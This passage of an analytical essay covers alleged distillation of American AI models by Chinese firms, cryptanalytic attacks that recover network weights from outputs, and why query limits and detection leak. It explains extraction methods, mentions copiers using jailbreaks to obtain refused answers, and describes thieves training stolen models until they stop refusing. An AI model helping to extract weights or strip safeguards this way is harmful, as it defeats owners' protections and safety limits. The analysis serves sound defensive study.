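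The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025, so either the list or the dates must be wrong. The general accusation could still be true. It matches what the American companies had reported, though those companies compete with the accused.

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. NDTV reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation also happens outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court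 to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kimi K3's performance partly supports the second view. The Information reports that it topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, thinks this challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. A student model that only imitates its teacher will rarely overtake it, so Moonshot probably contributed a good deal itself, although combining the best answers of several teachers could also help.

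If distillation is even one substantial factor, competitors can gain something valuable from a model without seeing its weights, so a model owner doesn't need to settle this argument.

### Recovering the weights from outputs

Distillation trains a student model to copy another model's behaviour, but the student ends up with different weights. Cryptographers can also calculate the original weights from a model's outputs, but so far only for small networks.

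Most of these attacks look for the points where a neuron switches on. (A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies an activation function such as ReLU.) Suppose a network has one neuron and computes

f(x) = 3 · max(2x − 4, 0).

An attacker who sends the model x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets back 0, 0, 6, 12 and 18. The output is flat up to 2 and then rises by 6 per step, so the neuron switches on at x = 2. Weights of 3 and 2 or of 1 and 6 can both produce max(6x − 12, 0), so the attacker can't tell which pair the original used, but either works as a copy. In a deep network, the attacker recovers the first layer this way, calculates its effect and moves on to the next.

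Earlier attacks usually assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) guesses the width of each layer, increasing the guess by one at a time and looking for patterns that appear only when it is right. The largest network in the paper's main results recognises handwritten digits and has about 55,000 parameters. Recovering it took between 44 minutes and two and a half hours and 8 to 14 million queries, or roughly 150 to 250 queries per parameter. The method doesn't work on language models, but at the same rate an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than a trillion queries.

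Some attackers see the network's exact numerical output. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses only the final label, such as "cat" or "dog". It rebuilt trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of random inputs.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that high agreement alone doesn't prove that an attacker has recovered the weights. They recovered some weights and learned the rest from labels. On two networks that classify small colour photos, their copies agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 per cent of inputs, even though their method had access to internal values that an ordinary user wouldn't see.

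Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, have come closest to recovering the weights of modern language models. They made working copies of individual blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open models. With high-precision arithmetic, the typical error in a block's output was below 1 per cent. With lower-precision formats it was 0.3 to 4.6 per cent, and no copy matched every stored weight. But they fed numbers into each block and read its output directly, and nobody knows how to get the same information from a complete model's answers.

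This limitation protects an online service better than a partly hidden model on a customer's machine. If an owner puts a few blocks in a TEE and leaves the rest of the model visible, as in some versions of OML's Melange, the host may be able to choose each block's inputs and read its outputs, which is the access the attack needs.

Shi and Fu also cite two larger attacks. One recovered an entire network with 1.2 million parameters, which is still thousands of times smaller than Llama-3-8B. The other used the probabilities that a language model's online interface returned with its answers to reconstruct the model's last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Owners can make the second attack harder by returning only text.

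### Why limits and checks leak

The simplest defence is to limit queries. A limit on each account works poorly, because the 16 million exchanges in the Anthropic case came to only about 670 per account. The limit would have to cover all of a copier's accounts together, and the model's owner usually doesn't know which accounts those are. A strict limit also affects honest customers. A hospital that processes 1,000 reports a day sends 365,000 queries a year, more than three times as many as the attack on Gemini used.

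Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. Copiers also spread their requests over pools of premium accounts and remove identifying information. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the copiers' software automatically switches to another route if one closes. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records.

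Providers can try to detect copying by looking for unusual behaviour, such as an account that runs day and night or reaches its maximum usage as soon as it opens. A hospital's automated systems might do both. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (both rates are invented). It would flag 22,800 copiers' accounts and almost 100,000 others, so about four out of five flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

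Such mistakes matter because the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security lists ways to do this, including shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and secretly sending the requests to a weaker model. A hospital flagged by mistake could get worse medical answers without knowing it. Secret switching also conflicts with the buyer's interest in verifying which model produced an answer. A service couldn't switch models unnoticed if it attached a cryptographic proof to every answer or ran the model in a TEE that attests to the hash of the weights.

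Keeping prompts private also makes copying harder to detect. A host that runs a model on encrypted prompts can count them, but can't tell whether they contain patient records or are designed to collect training data for a copy. The same is true of an owner whose model runs in a hospital's TEE, unless the hospital trusts the software inside to check the prompts.

Contracts offer some protection against this kind of copying. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, although distillation itself isn't illegal. These terms will probably deter a hospital, but they will do much less to stop a company that buys access under false names through a reseller in another country.

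### What hiding the weights is still worth

An owner who encrypts the weights perfectly still loses part of their value if competitors can learn the same abilities from the answers. Let q be the probability that competitors copy the model through its answers, and s the share of its value that the owner loses if they do. If this happens independently of theft, preventing the theft of the weights saves on average only a fraction

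1 − q · s

of what it would otherwise save.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $500 million and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone steals its weights. If nobody could copy the model through its answers, perfect protection of the weights would be worth $10 million a year. If q is 0.8 and s is 0.6, it is worth $5.2 million. The owner might get more for its money by spending part of the budget on identity checks and monitoring. This calculation applies only to the weights, and distillation doesn't reduce a hospital's reasons for encrypting its patient records.

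The main counterargument is that stolen weights do more damage than copied answers. A thief who gets the weights, for example with a forged attestation, immediately has the exact model, including abilities that a copier wouldn't have thought to ask about. Distillation takes time and computing power, and NDTV notes that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The thief can also query the stolen model without the owner's limits and see the probability of every possible token.

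Someone who steals a model's weights can also avoid the owner's safeguards. An online service can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. Cheng and the other designers point out that developers who release weights can no longer enforce safety limits, and the same is true when weights are stolen. The thief can remove any filters around the model and train it further until it stops refusing.

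A distilled copy, like a stolen model, doesn't have the owner's safeguards, but it learns mainly from the answers the original gave. If the original refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the copy learns very little about weapons from the refusal. Copiers can try to get the missing answers with jailbreaks, but someone with the weights doesn't need to.

The difference is therefore largest for models with dangerous abilities that the owner keeps out of the answers. It is much smaller for a model that only sorts radiology reports, because a competitor who collects enough of its answers to fine-tune a good public model may have little use for the weights.
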